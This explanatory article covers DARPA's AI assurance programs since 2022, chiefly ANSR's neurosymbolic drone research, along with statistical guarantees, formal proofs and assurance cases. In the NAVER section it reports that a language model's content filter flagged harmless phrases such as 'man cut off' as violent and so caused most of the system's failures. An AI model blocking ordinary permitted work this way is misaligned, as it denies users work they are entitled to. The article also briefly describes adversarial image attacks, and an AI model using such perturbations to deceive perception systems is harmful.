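# DARPA's AI assurance programs since 2022: ANSR, AI Forward and AI Quantified

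## What DARPA does and what it means to assure an AI system

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. The department created it in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and work it funded led to stealth technology, precision-guided munitions and the internet. Since 2022 DARPA has run three linked efforts to make artificial intelligence dependable enough for uses where a mistake can kill people. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit rules and logic. AI Forward brought researchers together to propose new lines of work. Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) looks for mathematical guarantees about generative models, which produce text, images and other content.

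All three efforts concern assurance, which means evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system will behave as required. The term "guarantee" is narrower and means a statement about a system's behavior that follows mathematically from stated assumptions, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

### How DARPA runs a program

DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so it pays companies, universities and institutes, which it calls performers, to do the research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), industry carried out 62 percent of the agency's research by value in fiscal year 2020 and universities 18 percent. The agency's budget was then about $3.5 billion a year, and roughly 100 program managers decided how to spend most of it.

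A DARPA program is a research effort with a fixed term, a technical goal and a manager who usually thought of it. Managers come from universities, companies and elsewhere in government. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, they typically serve less than five years, and about a quarter leave in any one year. A manager can choose among proposals without peer review, and can stop a failing project, if the office director and the agency's director agree. Program managers at the National Science Foundation, by contrast, generally inherit their programs and rely on reviewers' rankings. Matt Turek, then deputy director of the office behind the three AI efforts, said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that everyone is "on a clock" and that ideas come from the bottom up. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service worry that the turnover makes the agency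 forget what it has learned and pay for the same work twice.

A manager opens a program with a solicitation (formally a broad agency announcement), a public document that sets out goals, tasks and metrics and invites proposals. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a typical solicitation, divides the work into four technical areas: algorithms, assurance methods, a platform for demonstrations, and a "red team" that attacks the other teams' claims. The schedule has three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months, each ending in a demonstration. DARPA may use the metrics to decide whether to fund the next round of a program. One metric requires that a system lose less than 5 percent of its performance when evaluators change the scenario, for instance by altering how people and vehicles move.

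DARPA's AIQ solicitation, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), sets out two 18-month phases and divides the work between teams that derive mathematical results and teams that check them on real models. No organization may do both, which matters because a team testing its own theorem would have an incentive to choose favorable test cases. One of the checkers is the software company Kitware, which announced a $3.7 million contract in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

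### The office and the three waves

The Information Innovation Office, one of DARPA's six technical offices, started all three efforts. DARPA renamed it the Information Processing Techniques Office on May 20, 2026 (DARPA, 2026), so older documents use the earlier name. DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* reports that the new name is the original one, from an office that dates back to the 1960s and had a part in the origins of AI and computer networking. Assured AI is still on the office's agenda, and DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office* also lists a newer concern, the risk that what machines do will diverge from what people want.

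The office wants AI systems that people could "trust with our lives and not be foolish to do so", according to DARPA's *How to Create AI Tech We Can Trust* (2023), the notes to a podcast with Kathleen Fisher, then the office's director. Assurance is supposed to give people a good reason for that trust. This is harder than getting them to trust a system, since people trust machines for many bad reasons. Turek told CSIS, for example, that DARPA's research had found users over-trusting an AI system simply because their first few encounters with it went well.

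The office's interest in hybrid systems goes back to a scheme that sorts the history of AI into three waves. John Launchbury, then the office's director, described it in *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In the first wave, experts wrote down what they knew as rules, and a computer worked through the consequences. Tax software is the standard example. Such programs reason well about the facts they are given, but they cannot perceive. When DARPA challenged teams in 2004 to send driverless cars across 150 miles of desert, no car got further than eight miles, in part because the vision systems could not tell a rock from a shadow. Five cars finished a year later, an improvement Launchbury attributes mainly to machine learning.

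The second wave is machine learning, in which engineers train a neural network instead of writing rules. They show it tens of thousands of examples and adjust its internal numbers slightly after each, until most of its answers are right. Launchbury called the results "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable." A network may label thousands of pictures correctly and then give an answer that no person would.

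The third wave was mostly a hope for systems that would build models of how things in the world come about, and use them to reason in context and explain their answers. In Launchbury's example, a program with a model of how a hand moves across the page might learn a handwritten character from one or two samples, where an ordinary network needs 50,000 or more. *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a set of slides by DARPA's deputy director (Highnam, 2018), labels the three waves "describe," "recognize" and "explain." Launchbury expected the third wave to come from combining the first two, and DARPA's interest in neurosymbolic systems began with this idea. These systems combine neural networks with explicit rules, logic or programs. The networks can handle input such as a camera feed, and engineers can inspect and analyze the rules. DARPA (2022) gave essentially the same reasoning when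 it announced ANSR.

DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years, and listed "limited performance guarantees" among the faults of second-wave systems. The sum covered both existing and new programs, about 50 by DARPA's count. The campaign, which is now over, also relied on AI Exploration, a faster kind of funding in which small projects start within three months of a call and have 18 months from award to show whether an idea is feasible. Ideas from AI Forward later fed into AI Exploration.

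The scheme has held up only in part. Launchbury wrote that second-wave systems had minimal ability to reason, and the ANSR solicitation called the trend toward ever larger models unsustainable, but developers kept enlarging them. By August 2026, a DARPA program manager was showing slides, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), that credit computing power and data for "amazing progress" and list DeepSeek R1, a large language model trained on data like the others, as a "powerful reasoning model". Turek had been more careful in 2024. He doubted that scale alone would lead to human-level intelligence but said he did not know how far it could go, and he presented hybrid systems as one way for DARPA to hedge its bets. The complaint that second-wave systems are unreliable in individual cases has held up better, and it is the one relevant to assurance. Marge still lists opaque decisions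 and safety filters that fail under stress among the problems to solve.

### Testing, statistical guarantees and proof

Testing can find faults in a program but often can't rule them out, because each run checks only one input. An engineer can test a program that sorts numbers by running it on some lists and checking the results. But twenty different numbers can be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 77 years to get through lists of that length alone.

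This is a practical worry even for sorting. TimSort, the default sorting method in Java and Python, finds stretches of the list that are already in order and keeps track of them on a stack while it merges them. Java's version calculated how much room the stack needed from a rule about the lengths of the stretches, and the rule was wrong. Ordinary use would rarely reveal the error. According to *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024), researchers found it while trying to prove the program correct. Java's version was still faulty some time later. Its stack had room for 49 stretches, and *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018) presented an input that needed 50 and made the program fail.

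A formal proof covers every input at once, because it proceeds by argument and not by sampling. For a loop, the person writing the proof finds a condition that is true at the start, shows that each pass through the loop keeps it true, and shows that the condition at the end implies the required result. The required result is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. For sorting, if the input is a list a and the output is a list b of n numbers, it has two parts:

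- b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, so the output is in order;
- b is a permutation of a, so the output holds the same numbers as the input, each as many times as before.

Without the requirement that the output be a permutation of the input, a program that answers every request with a row of zeros is provably correct. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes a course in which nine groups of students tried to verify sorting programs. Nearly all could prove that the output was sorted, but proving that it was a permutation of the input was the hardest part. A few groups wrote specifications that contradicted themselves, and the tool could not detect this. That is a serious failure because anything can be proved from a contradiction. The researchers who repaired TimSort proved that the new version would not overrun its array, but they did not prove that it sorts, which is a different specification.

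False assumptions can also make a proof unreliable. *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY* (2019) found that Java's standard linked list mishandles integer overflow, which happens when a count exceeds the largest number the machine can store. A proof that assumed whole numbers have no upper limit, as in ordinary mathematics, could have missed the error.

Nobody can prove that a neural network labels photographs correctly, because nobody can define, in terms of pixel values, what makes a picture a picture of a panda. An engineer can instead test the network on images drawn at random from the population it will be used on, and work out how high its error rate could plausibly be. If the true error rate is p, the chance that the network labels n such images without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So if it labels 3,000 images without a mistake, the engineer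 can say with 95 percent confidence that it errs on no more than about one image in a thousand.

Networks do make mistakes, and for that case a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test images,

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

A network that gets 200 images wrong out of 10,000 has an observed error rate of 2 percent. With δ at 0.05, the added term is about 1.2 percentage points, so the engineer can put the true rate below 3.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. Unlike a test score, this statistical guarantee covers untested images, but it limits only how often the network fails and doesn't show whether it is right about a particular image. It also requires the test images to be independent draws from the same source as the images in use. If the sources differ, which researchers call distribution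 shift, the bound is no longer justified, even though the arithmetic is correct.

An opponent can cause such a shift on purpose. Launchbury describes an engineer who worked backward from a network's calculations to create a distortion people could not see. When the distortion was added to a photograph of a panda, the network labeled the animal a gibbon with 99 percent certainty. Turek gives physical examples, such as a sticker that makes a system mistake a tank for a school bus. The assumption behind the bound is therefore doubtful for military uses, because an enemy does not pick images at random.

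An engineer may still be able to prove something about the image network by replacing "label correctly" with "do not change the label", a more modest specification that someone can write down. The proof would show that, for one particular image, every other image whose pixels differ from it by no more than a small amount ε receives the same label. That would rule out the panda trick at that image for distortions up to that size. It would not show that the original label was right, and it would not cover a sticker that changes the pixels by more than ε.

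These difficulties are greater with language models. DARPA writes in *AIQ* that evaluators now give AI systems the kind of quizzes they would give a person, and that there is "no reason to believe" the answers would survive a simple rewording of the question. The program therefore seeks mathematics that predicts performance on questions nobody has asked yet, and its solicitation sets a target of predictions within 5 percent of the measured value. Meeting that target in tests would be good evidence for a theory, but a guarantee would also require the theory's assumptions to hold in the field. DARPA acknowledges that assurance has limits in the ANSR solicitation, which asks teams to map both the "assured regions" of a system's behavior for given specifications and the regions where they can offer no assurance.

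### Timeline

- **June 2022.** DARPA issues the ANSR solicitation on June 1 and tells proposers to budget for a start in January 2023.
- **June to August 2023.** AI Forward holds its two workshops, online on June 13–16 and in Boston from July 31 to August 2, on the dates in CSIAC's *How do we build artificial intelligence and machine learning systems*. About 200 people take part, by the count in DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*.
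- **May and June 2024.** DARPA (2024) announces AIQ on May 29 and issues the solicitation on June 4, with January 2025 as the planned start.
- **June 2026.** On June 1 the agency releases DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda for a new program with the National Science Foundation and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It draws on a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies.

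## How ANSR combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning

DARPA started ANSR because it was dissatisfied with both of the usual ways of building autonomous machines. In the solicitation, it acknowledged that machine learning had improved a great deal since 2016 but said that the technology's limits still kept highly autonomous systems out of reach. Neural networks are opaque, can fail on unfamiliar or altered inputs, and are hard to repair. A programmer can fix a fault in ordinary code by correcting the line that causes it, but the usual remedy for a network is more training, which may not remove the fault.

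An earlier DARPA program, Assured Autonomy, worked around this by monitoring the network and switching to a recovery routine when something looked wrong. That keeps a vehicle safe, but a brittle network can trigger the recovery routine so often that the vehicle fails its mission.

Symbolic systems, which run on rules, state machines and equations of motion, have roughly the opposite faults. Engineers can prove things about them, but they cope badly with uncertainty, and nobody has managed to write down enough rules. DARPA's example is Cyc, a long-running attempt to record common sense, which holds tens of millions of rules but is still inadequate for many everyday tasks.

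DARPA hypothesized that neural networks fail largely because they can't use background knowledge and because they treat observations as unrelated when a common cause produced them. For example, a person expects a car that drives behind a house to come out the other side, but a network that labels each video frame separately can't make that prediction. Combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning might therefore make a system more reliable and easier to analyze. The evidence in 2022 was thin. DARPA cited two studies and described them as results for specific applications.

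### What DARPA asked for and who got the work

The solicitation defines a trustworthy system by three conditions. The system must be robust to realistic changes in its surroundings and to an opponent's tampering. An assurance framework must gather and analyze different kinds of evidence about the system's safety and risks. The system's behavior must be predictable with respect to some specification and to models of "fitness". These conditions don't strictly require a proof. DARPA admitted that trustworthiness is hard to quantify and made measuring it part of the research.

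The algorithms area is the largest of the program's four technical areas. Its teams build the hybrid systems, and the assurance teams translate those systems into a form they can analyze against a specification. In the first of three phases, teams test route planning on the assumption that the drone sees perfectly, and test perception on flights that people guide. The second phase combines planning and perception in simulation, and the third tests the combined system in live exercises at military sites, where the drone has to survey a dense urban area unaided.

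DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the teams. Eight organizations develop algorithms: the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the University of Central Florida, SRI International, Monash University, Carnegie Mellon University, Vanderbilt University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Collins Aerospace. SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins also work on assurance. Systems & Technology Research (STR) provides the test platform, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory evaluates everyone's work. Unlike AIQ, ANSR lets the same organization build a system and argue for its safety, and relies on Johns Hopkins to challenge that argument independently.

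ANSR is small by the standards of the AI industry. It received $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024 and $19 million in 2025, with $4 million planned for 2026 as it neared its end, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025).

### The drone and its rules

*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes the program's test platform, a simulator in which a small drone searches a neighborhood for a particular vehicle. Suppose the target is a red sedan with a garage to its right. The drone receives camera images and also symbols: a polygon that marks the search area, the probability that the car is in each quarter of that area, and the spatial relation between the car and the garage. Other polygons mark keep-out zones, some of which apply only at certain times. The drone may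 leave the search area if that helps it find the car, but it must not cross an active keep-out zone.

The drone has to recognize the right car and plan a lawful route to it. Researchers have combined neural networks with symbolic reasoning for such tasks in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the task the network handles.

### A network that feeds symbols to a reasoner

In the most direct arrangement, neural networks turn a picture into statements and a logic program draws conclusions from them. A group at Monash has built several systems that work this way. The acknowledgements of *HYDRA* (2024) credit ANSR by name and award number. *NAVER* (Cai, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system from the same group with a more explicit logical core, but the preprint names no funder.

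NAVER takes an image and a description of the object to find. A language model lists the relevant kinds of object, such as cars and garages, and a detector locates each one and gives it a confidence score. The language model then turns the description into a rule in ProbLog, a language for logic with probabilities. For example, the rule might be that X is the target if it is a car, it is red and a garage is to its right. Other networks estimate how likely each car is to meet each condition, and the logic program combines the estimates.

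For example, the detector might find two cars. For the first, the networks give probabilities of 0.9 that it is a car, 0.8 that it is red and 0.95 that a garage is on its right. For the second, they give 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1. If the conditions are independent, the first car scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68, and the second about 0.09. The second car is more likely to be red, but the rule eliminates it because there is probably no garage on its right. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, then checks the first car and outputs yes or no. If the output is no, the system moves to the next candidate or starts over.

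The system outputs an object together with the rule and the numbers behind the choice, so an engineer can find which step went wrong. But the reasoner can't correct for a car the detector missed, and the confidences may not be accurate probabilities. The system also depends on every component giving a usable answer. Cai and colleagues traced most of its few outright failures to the language model's content filter, which wrongly flagged phrases such as "man cut off" (a man only half in the picture) as violent.

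The benefit of adding logic depends on the networks. On RefCOCO, a standard set of images with descriptions, a weak detector found the right object 55.0 percent of the time on its own and 70.1 percent inside NAVER. A much stronger detector went from 95.1 to 96.2 percent. With another detector, NAVER did better than the detector alone on two benchmarks and worse on two others, although the paper says it always did better.

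*NEUSIS* (2024) extends this compositional approach to a whole drone mission, with perception, reasoning and planning, and its benchmarks use ANSR's simulator.

### Rules that shape the training

Engineers can also use the rules while training the network, then deploy it without a separate reasoner. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) presents a method developed at UCLA for doing this with networks that produce an answer one piece at a time, as language models do. The paper's acknowledgements cite an ANSR contract.

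Suppose that a network plans the drone's route as a series of moves north, south, east or west. Ordinary training pushes it to imitate good routes. The UCLA method adds a penalty for breaking a rule α, for example that the route must never enter a keep-out zone. If p(α) is the total probability that the network gives to all the routes that obey the rule, the penalty is

−log p(α).

The penalty is about 0.11 for a network that puts 90 percent of its probability on lawful routes and about 0.69 for one that puts 50 percent there. Training lowers the penalty by moving probability toward lawful routes.

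The difficulty is calculating p(α). There are about 1.1 trillion routes of 20 moves, and the probability of each move depends on all the moves before it, which rules out the usual shortcuts. Ahmed and colleagues therefore approximate. They draw one route y from the network and ask, for each position i, how likely each possible move would be if every other move stayed as it was. They then replace p(α) with

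Σ ∏ᵢ p(ỹᵢ | y₋ᵢ),

where y₋ᵢ is the sampled route without its i-th move, and the sum runs over all routes ỹ that obey the rule. Each factor now depends on only one new move. If the rule can take the form of a compact circuit of ANDs and ORs, a computer can add up the lawful routes without listing them, by reusing partial results. For 20 moves with four choices each, the network has to evaluate only 80 variants of the sampled route.

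The method trains an ordinary network on both the rule and the examples, so the network needs no reasoner in flight. Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on Sudoku and on finding shortest paths across maps from the game *Warcraft*. The trained models were more accurate and broke the rules less often.

The penalty makes violations less likely but does not rule them out, which matters for a keep-out zone. It also takes account only of routes near the sampled ones. For some rules, the circuit becomes impossibly large. Mission changes are also a problem. If a commander adds a zone on the morning of the flight, the network contains no rule to edit, so the engineers would have to retrain it unless they had made the zones part of its input.

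### A readable program in place of the network

Another approach uses learning to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, in the form of a short program that people can read and verify. That program then controls the flight. DARPA's example is 2020 work by Anderson and colleagues. According to DARPA, the policies performed well in a familiar environment and did not crash in an unfamiliar one. Because the work predates ANSR, it shows what the agency hoped for rather than what ANSR achieved.

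The solicitation outlines how such learning might work. After a round of ordinary training, a search combines ready-made parts, such as equations or fragments of code, into a program that tries to reproduce the data. The program is fed back into the training, and the two steps alternate until it stops changing. For the drone, the program might be "if the nearest keep-out zone is less than 20 meters ahead, turn away from it; otherwise fly toward the most likely quarter of the search area". An engineer can calculate the drone's turning circle and try to prove that 20 meters is enough.

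Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, describe a way to extract a state machine from an existing neural network. Engineers restrict the network's internal values to a few settings, such as on and off, and record which patterns of values follow which. Ten on-off values have only 1,024 possible patterns, and a standard algorithm can use the transitions between them to build a state machine much smaller than the original network.

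A short program has to leave things out. It can work with distances and zones, but it can't recognize a red sedan in an array of pixels, so the drone still needs a neural network for that. A learned program may also have no suitable instruction for a situation that never came up in training. DARPA made the same complaint about hand-written rules.

### A symbolic check on a learned policy

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and examine what it does. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) did this at Vanderbilt with a simulated drone. They acknowledge a DARPA contract without naming ANSR, but the contract number belongs to the same 2023 series as the Monash and UCLA awards, and Vanderbilt is an ANSR performer.

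The drone flies on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, 22 of which contain obstacles. A network receives the drone's position and its goal as four whole numbers and chooses one of four directions or no move. The network is part of a behavior tree, a chart of checks and actions that a robot works through from the top at every step. Since there are only 10,000 possible inputs, the tool runs the network on every one and records its choices in a table. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, then tests two specifications: the drone never enters an obstacle, and it always eventually reaches its goal unless the goal is inside an obstacle.

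The researchers tested two networks, one with perfect accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95 percent. Both satisfied the obstacle rule, but only the first always reached its goal. For the second, the checker produced a counterexample in which the network kept choosing an action that made no progress, so the drone stopped permanently. The accuracy score would hardly have revealed this, since one wrong choice in 2,000 is enough to strand the drone if that choice is to stay in place.

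This is a proof, and the checker took at most about 33 seconds for either specification. But the proof covers only a very small world where the drone always knows its location. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, the table would need 100 million rows, and no table could list every possible camera image. The tool has other modes for larger inputs, but the experiment did not use them. The check also does not fix the faults it finds.

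It also covers only what someone thought to specify. When Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt a drone controller that another research group had published, they found that one low-battery event could hide a later, critical one, so that the drone failed to land. The controller had no neural network, and its original specification did not mention the battery.

### Language models as components

DARPA's solicitation presented ANSR as a departure from the trend toward giant models, but ANSR's teams soon began using such models as components. In *HYDRA*, a language model proposes instructions, a separate learned controller decides which to follow, and the language model turns the chosen ones into code. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* describes TrinityNS, a framework that combines large pretrained models with logic programming. It lists SRI's funding as $5.4 million.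 At UCLA, Ahmed and colleagues applied their penalty to a language model, using the rule that no word from a given list may appear. The model's output became much less toxic by an automatic measure, with almost no loss of fluency.

The language model in NAVER mostly translates, and a small one is good enough. On a harder set of descriptions, the system found the right object 91.1 percent of the time with a three-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network). With a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it was right 85.8 percent of the time and took about nine times as long per image.

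Using a language model as translator weakens the case for assurance. If the model translates "a garage to its right" as "a garage to its left", the logic program will pick the wrong car even though its reasoning is valid. Cai and colleagues name the language model's ability to write logic as their system's main limitation. NAVER's last step might catch such a mistake, but that step is another neural network.

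### Neurosymbolic methods and scaling

In a 2025 article, Velasquez, who had succeeded Sandeep Neema as ANSR's program manager by 2023, made the broader argument that neurosymbolic methods could make the field less dependent on scaling, which means improving models by adding data, computing power and parameters. His co-authors include Neema and a researcher at the laboratory that evaluates ANSR, so the article is best read as a case for the program's premise made by people with ties to the program.

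Part of the argument is about the money and energy needed to train large models. Velasquez and colleagues cite an estimate of $191 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra, about four times ANSR's entire four-year budget. Velasquez told the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) that "you have to be a big tech company to get into the industry". He and his colleagues also compare a brain, which uses about 3.15 megawatt-hours in its first 18 years, with GPT-3, which took 1,287 megawatt-hours to train. The comparison is less damning than it looks, because millions of people can share one trained model. By their figures, AI models double their parameters about every six months, whereas computer chips doubled their transistors about every two years. As transistors shrank, the power needed for a given area of chip stayed roughly constant for decades. AI has had no similar limit on its power use,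 and Velasquez and colleagues hope that symbolic knowledge could provide one.

The article also describes training as a search across a landscape, where networks move easily over smooth parts but get stuck in jagged ones. On this view, very large models succeed because extra data and parameters smooth the landscape. The article proposes that a small network might do as well if symbolic reasoning helped it across the jagged parts, but it reports no experiment that tests this.

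ANSR's better evidence comes from individual systems. One, which predicts how an off-road vehicle will move, has the laws of physics built in. It matched the best existing method with 1 percent of the training data and 96.9 percent fewer parameters. Another, Ctrl-G, pairs a seven-billion-parameter language model with a smaller probabilistic model that enforces logical constraints on the text. Human judges preferred its output to that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by more than 30 percent. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Ctrl-G does not avoid the cost of training a large model, because it learns its smaller model from one.

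The claims about reasoning have aged worst. Velasquez and colleagues wrote that current models do not learn to reason and only fit statistical patterns, citing tests of models up to OpenAI's o1, though they said only that scaling alone "may not suffice". In *How large language models need symbolism*, Deng and Li (2025) likewise thought that language models often fail at the multi-step reasoning that innovation requires. By the end of 2026, large models had solved famous open problems in mathematics. It is hard to see how they could have done so by matching patterns in any sense that excludes reasoning.

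This doesn't quite establish the opposite view, that "scaling is all you need", which Belle and Marcus reject in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. Some of the new mathematics has gone through proof checkers, which are symbolic programs, and a language model combined with a proof checker is a neurosymbolic system. Deng and Li's other point, that scaling works only where data are plentiful, still partly applies to military uses. So does the point about cost, since a small drone can't carry a data center and may lose its connection to one.

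DARPA funds many ideas as hedges, so Forecast International's analyst read too much into ANSR's existence by taking it as a sign that confidence in ever-larger networks was misplaced. NAVER's results suggest, if anything, that logic adds less to accuracy as the networks improve. The stronger reason to keep the symbolic part is assurance. Vanderbilt's network was 99.95 percent accurate, but it took a model checker to show that it would leave the drone stranded. Velasquez and colleagues use the word "antithesis" in their title but end by calling the two approaches complementary, which better fits the evidence through 2026.

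## How ANSR builds a case for safety and what its teams demonstrated

Readable rules make a drone easier to analyze, but someone still has to decide whether it is safe enough to fly. Engineers in fields such as aviation support that decision with an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It starts with a broad claim, such as that the drone will not hit anything, and divides it into narrower claims until each is supported by a proof, a test result or a stated assumption. DARPA had already funded a framework for such arguments under Assured Autonomy. ANSR's teams have to extend assurance cases to systems that combine neural networks with rules, and to requirements that change between missions.

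### The mission and its metrics

In ANSR's test mission, a drone scouts part of a dense city without a pilot. A soldier marks the area, and the drone decides where to look and works out who is friendly, hostile or neutral. It then builds a "common operating picture", a military unit's shared map. When DARPA wrote the solicitation, soldiers did this work themselves by watching a drone's video feed. The drone also carries an "effects payload", which usually means a weapon. A person supervises the payload's use, but DARPA still wanted strong guarantees that the drone would avoid collisions and complete its mission.

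The baseline is a drone that people fly remotely with help from the best machine learning of the time. DARPA projected that such software would recognize 60 percent of objects after moderate training, and no more than 30 to 40 percent of activities. The target is an order-of-magnitude improvement. For object recognition, this presumably means cutting errors from 40 percent to about 4, since accuracy of 60 percent can't improve tenfold. DARPA also planned to score how complete and timely the map is, how much human effort the mission takes, and how quickly the drone acts on what it detects.

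If a team has argued that the drone is safe in light wind and Johns Hopkins can make it crash in light wind, the crash counts against the argument, even if the drone does well on average. These tests need many different scenes. The program's simulator, which STR is developing with help from Microsoft, generates them at random in large numbers, according to STR's *HAMERITT*. Random scenes suit the statistical bounds that engineers use for neural networks, but these bounds apply only to the kinds of scene the simulator can produce.

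### From a requirement to an argument

DARPA did not prescribe one method of assurance, and no complete ANSR assurance case appears to be public. But the solicitation and related research show how the parts of one fit together.

Engineers begin by writing the requirements in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For the drone, two requirements might be:

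- always (if zone z is active, the drone is outside z);
- eventually (the drone has scanned the whole search area).

The second is needed because a drone that never takes off would satisfy the first. A commander may add a zone at short notice, so the engineers must either prove that the drone obeys the rule for every possible set of zones or repeat the analysis before the flight.

They then give each component a contract, which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. The route planner's contract might be that if the reported position is accurate to within a meter, the drone stays outside every active zone. The perception system's contract would be that the reported position is that accurate. If it isn't, the planner meets its contract even when the drone enters an active zone, so the safety argument also needs evidence that the perception system meets its own contract.

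The kind of evidence depends on the component. Engineers can often prove that a short program meets its contract. Specialized tools can prove limited facts about a neural network, for example, that small changes to an image will not change its label. ANSR helped pay for work on a contest among these tools, according to the acknowledgements of *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). For a large perception network in a real city, testing is usually the only option.

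Some assumptions are about conditions that nobody can know before takeoff. A proof may hold only in light wind, for example, so a small program called a runtime monitor can measure the wind during the flight and respond if it gets too strong. The response is an important part of the design. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (2024) contrasts its monitors, which a robot's control program can react to, with an earlier design in which the control program could not react to violations. But a monitor can only check what it can measure. If the camera misses a power line, a monitor that relies on the same camera will miss it too. A monitor that sends the drone home too often will also ruin the mission, which was DARPA's complaint about Assured Autonomy.

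DARPA expected that teams would not be able to analyze everything the drone might do, and asked them to estimate the risk in the rest. It wanted the assured region to cover as much of the expected mission as possible. One way to enlarge that region is to weaken the specification. For example, a team might be able to prove that the drone stays at least 20 meters from buildings in light wind, but only 10 meters in moderate wind. Requiring only 10 meters would extend the assured region to moderate wind, but it would also allow the drone to fly closer to buildings. A large assured region is therefore not good evidence of safety until one knows what the specification requires.

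The last step is to assemble the argument. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) includes part of a case for a surveillance drone called ArduCopter. The case's top claims are intent (the requirements capture what people want), correctness (the drone meets them) and innocuity (anything else the drone does is harmless). Formal proof helps mostly with correctness and cannot show, for example, that the commander drew the keep-out zones in the right places.

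Combining many kinds of evidence does not remove every gap either. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a review of case studies, covers a DARPA underwater vehicle whose engineers used neural network verification, simulation, runtime monitoring and analysis of the whole control loop. The review still lists two open problems: the vehicle's surroundings are uncertain, and it can observe only part of them.

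### Why a proof can leave the risk in perception

Suppose a team proves that the drone's rules always steer it around an obstacle, provided that perception reports the obstacle correctly. Suppose also that perception misses the obstacle in 2 percent of encounters. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 encounters is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

or about 87 percent. The proof is still valid, because it covers only the encounters in which perception works. It has moved the risk into perception and has not removed it. A miss won't always cause a crash, since the drone may have been flying clear of the obstacle anyway, but in those encounters the proof offers no protection.

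The proof is still useful because it lets the team stop testing the rules and concentrate on perception. But to reduce the chance of any miss in 100 encounters to 1 percent, perception could miss only about one obstacle in 10,000. To show that with 95 percent confidence, the team would need about 30,000 test encounters with no misses.

The result also depends on the assumption that misses are independent. In an extreme case, if fog blinded the camera completely on 2 percent of flights and it worked perfectly on the rest, the average miss rate would still be 2 percent. Only 2 percent of flights would include a miss, but on those the camera would miss every obstacle. Dependence also limits the benefit of a backup sensor. If a second sensor missed 2 percent of obstacles independently of the first, both would miss the same obstacle only 0.04 percent of the time, and the 87 percent chance of at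 least one miss per flight would fall to about 4 percent. Fog that blinds both sensors would cancel much of that gain.

### Published demonstrations

In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) give one of the most complete public examples of an argument that combines proofs, tests and assumptions. Two of them work at Berkeley, an ANSR performer, but they do not present the tool as ANSR work. ScenicProver lets engineers write a contract for each component and support it with a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, repeated simulations, or a stated assumption. It then calculates a lower limit on the probability that the whole system meets its specification, and prints an assurance case that traces the result back to the evidence.

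The calculation is simple for two components that both have to work. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and the other with probability at least p₂, both hold together with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This is true even if the two components tend to fail at the same time. The confidence levels multiply, assuming the engineers gathered the two pieces of evidence independently.

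Vin and colleagues first applied the tool to a car that must brake before it gets too close to the car ahead. Radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the car uses the middle of the three values. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee, but when the radar and laser are both accurate, the middle value must be accurate too, whatever the camera's estimate. The researchers could therefore prove that perception works when both conditions hold, as they did in 35 percent of the scenarios, and spend all their simulation time on the other 65 percent.

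After eight hours of simulation, the tool found with 99.8 percent confidence that the car had at least a 94.59 percent chance of keeping its distance. Without the sensor guarantees, the same amount of testing gave a minimum of only 91.55 percent, which the combined method beat in 15 minutes. But a minimum of 94.59 percent still allows more than one failure in 20, far too many for a real brake. More testing of perception could not have raised the figure above 99 percent, because the researchers assumed that the brakes would perform as specified in only 99 percent of cases.

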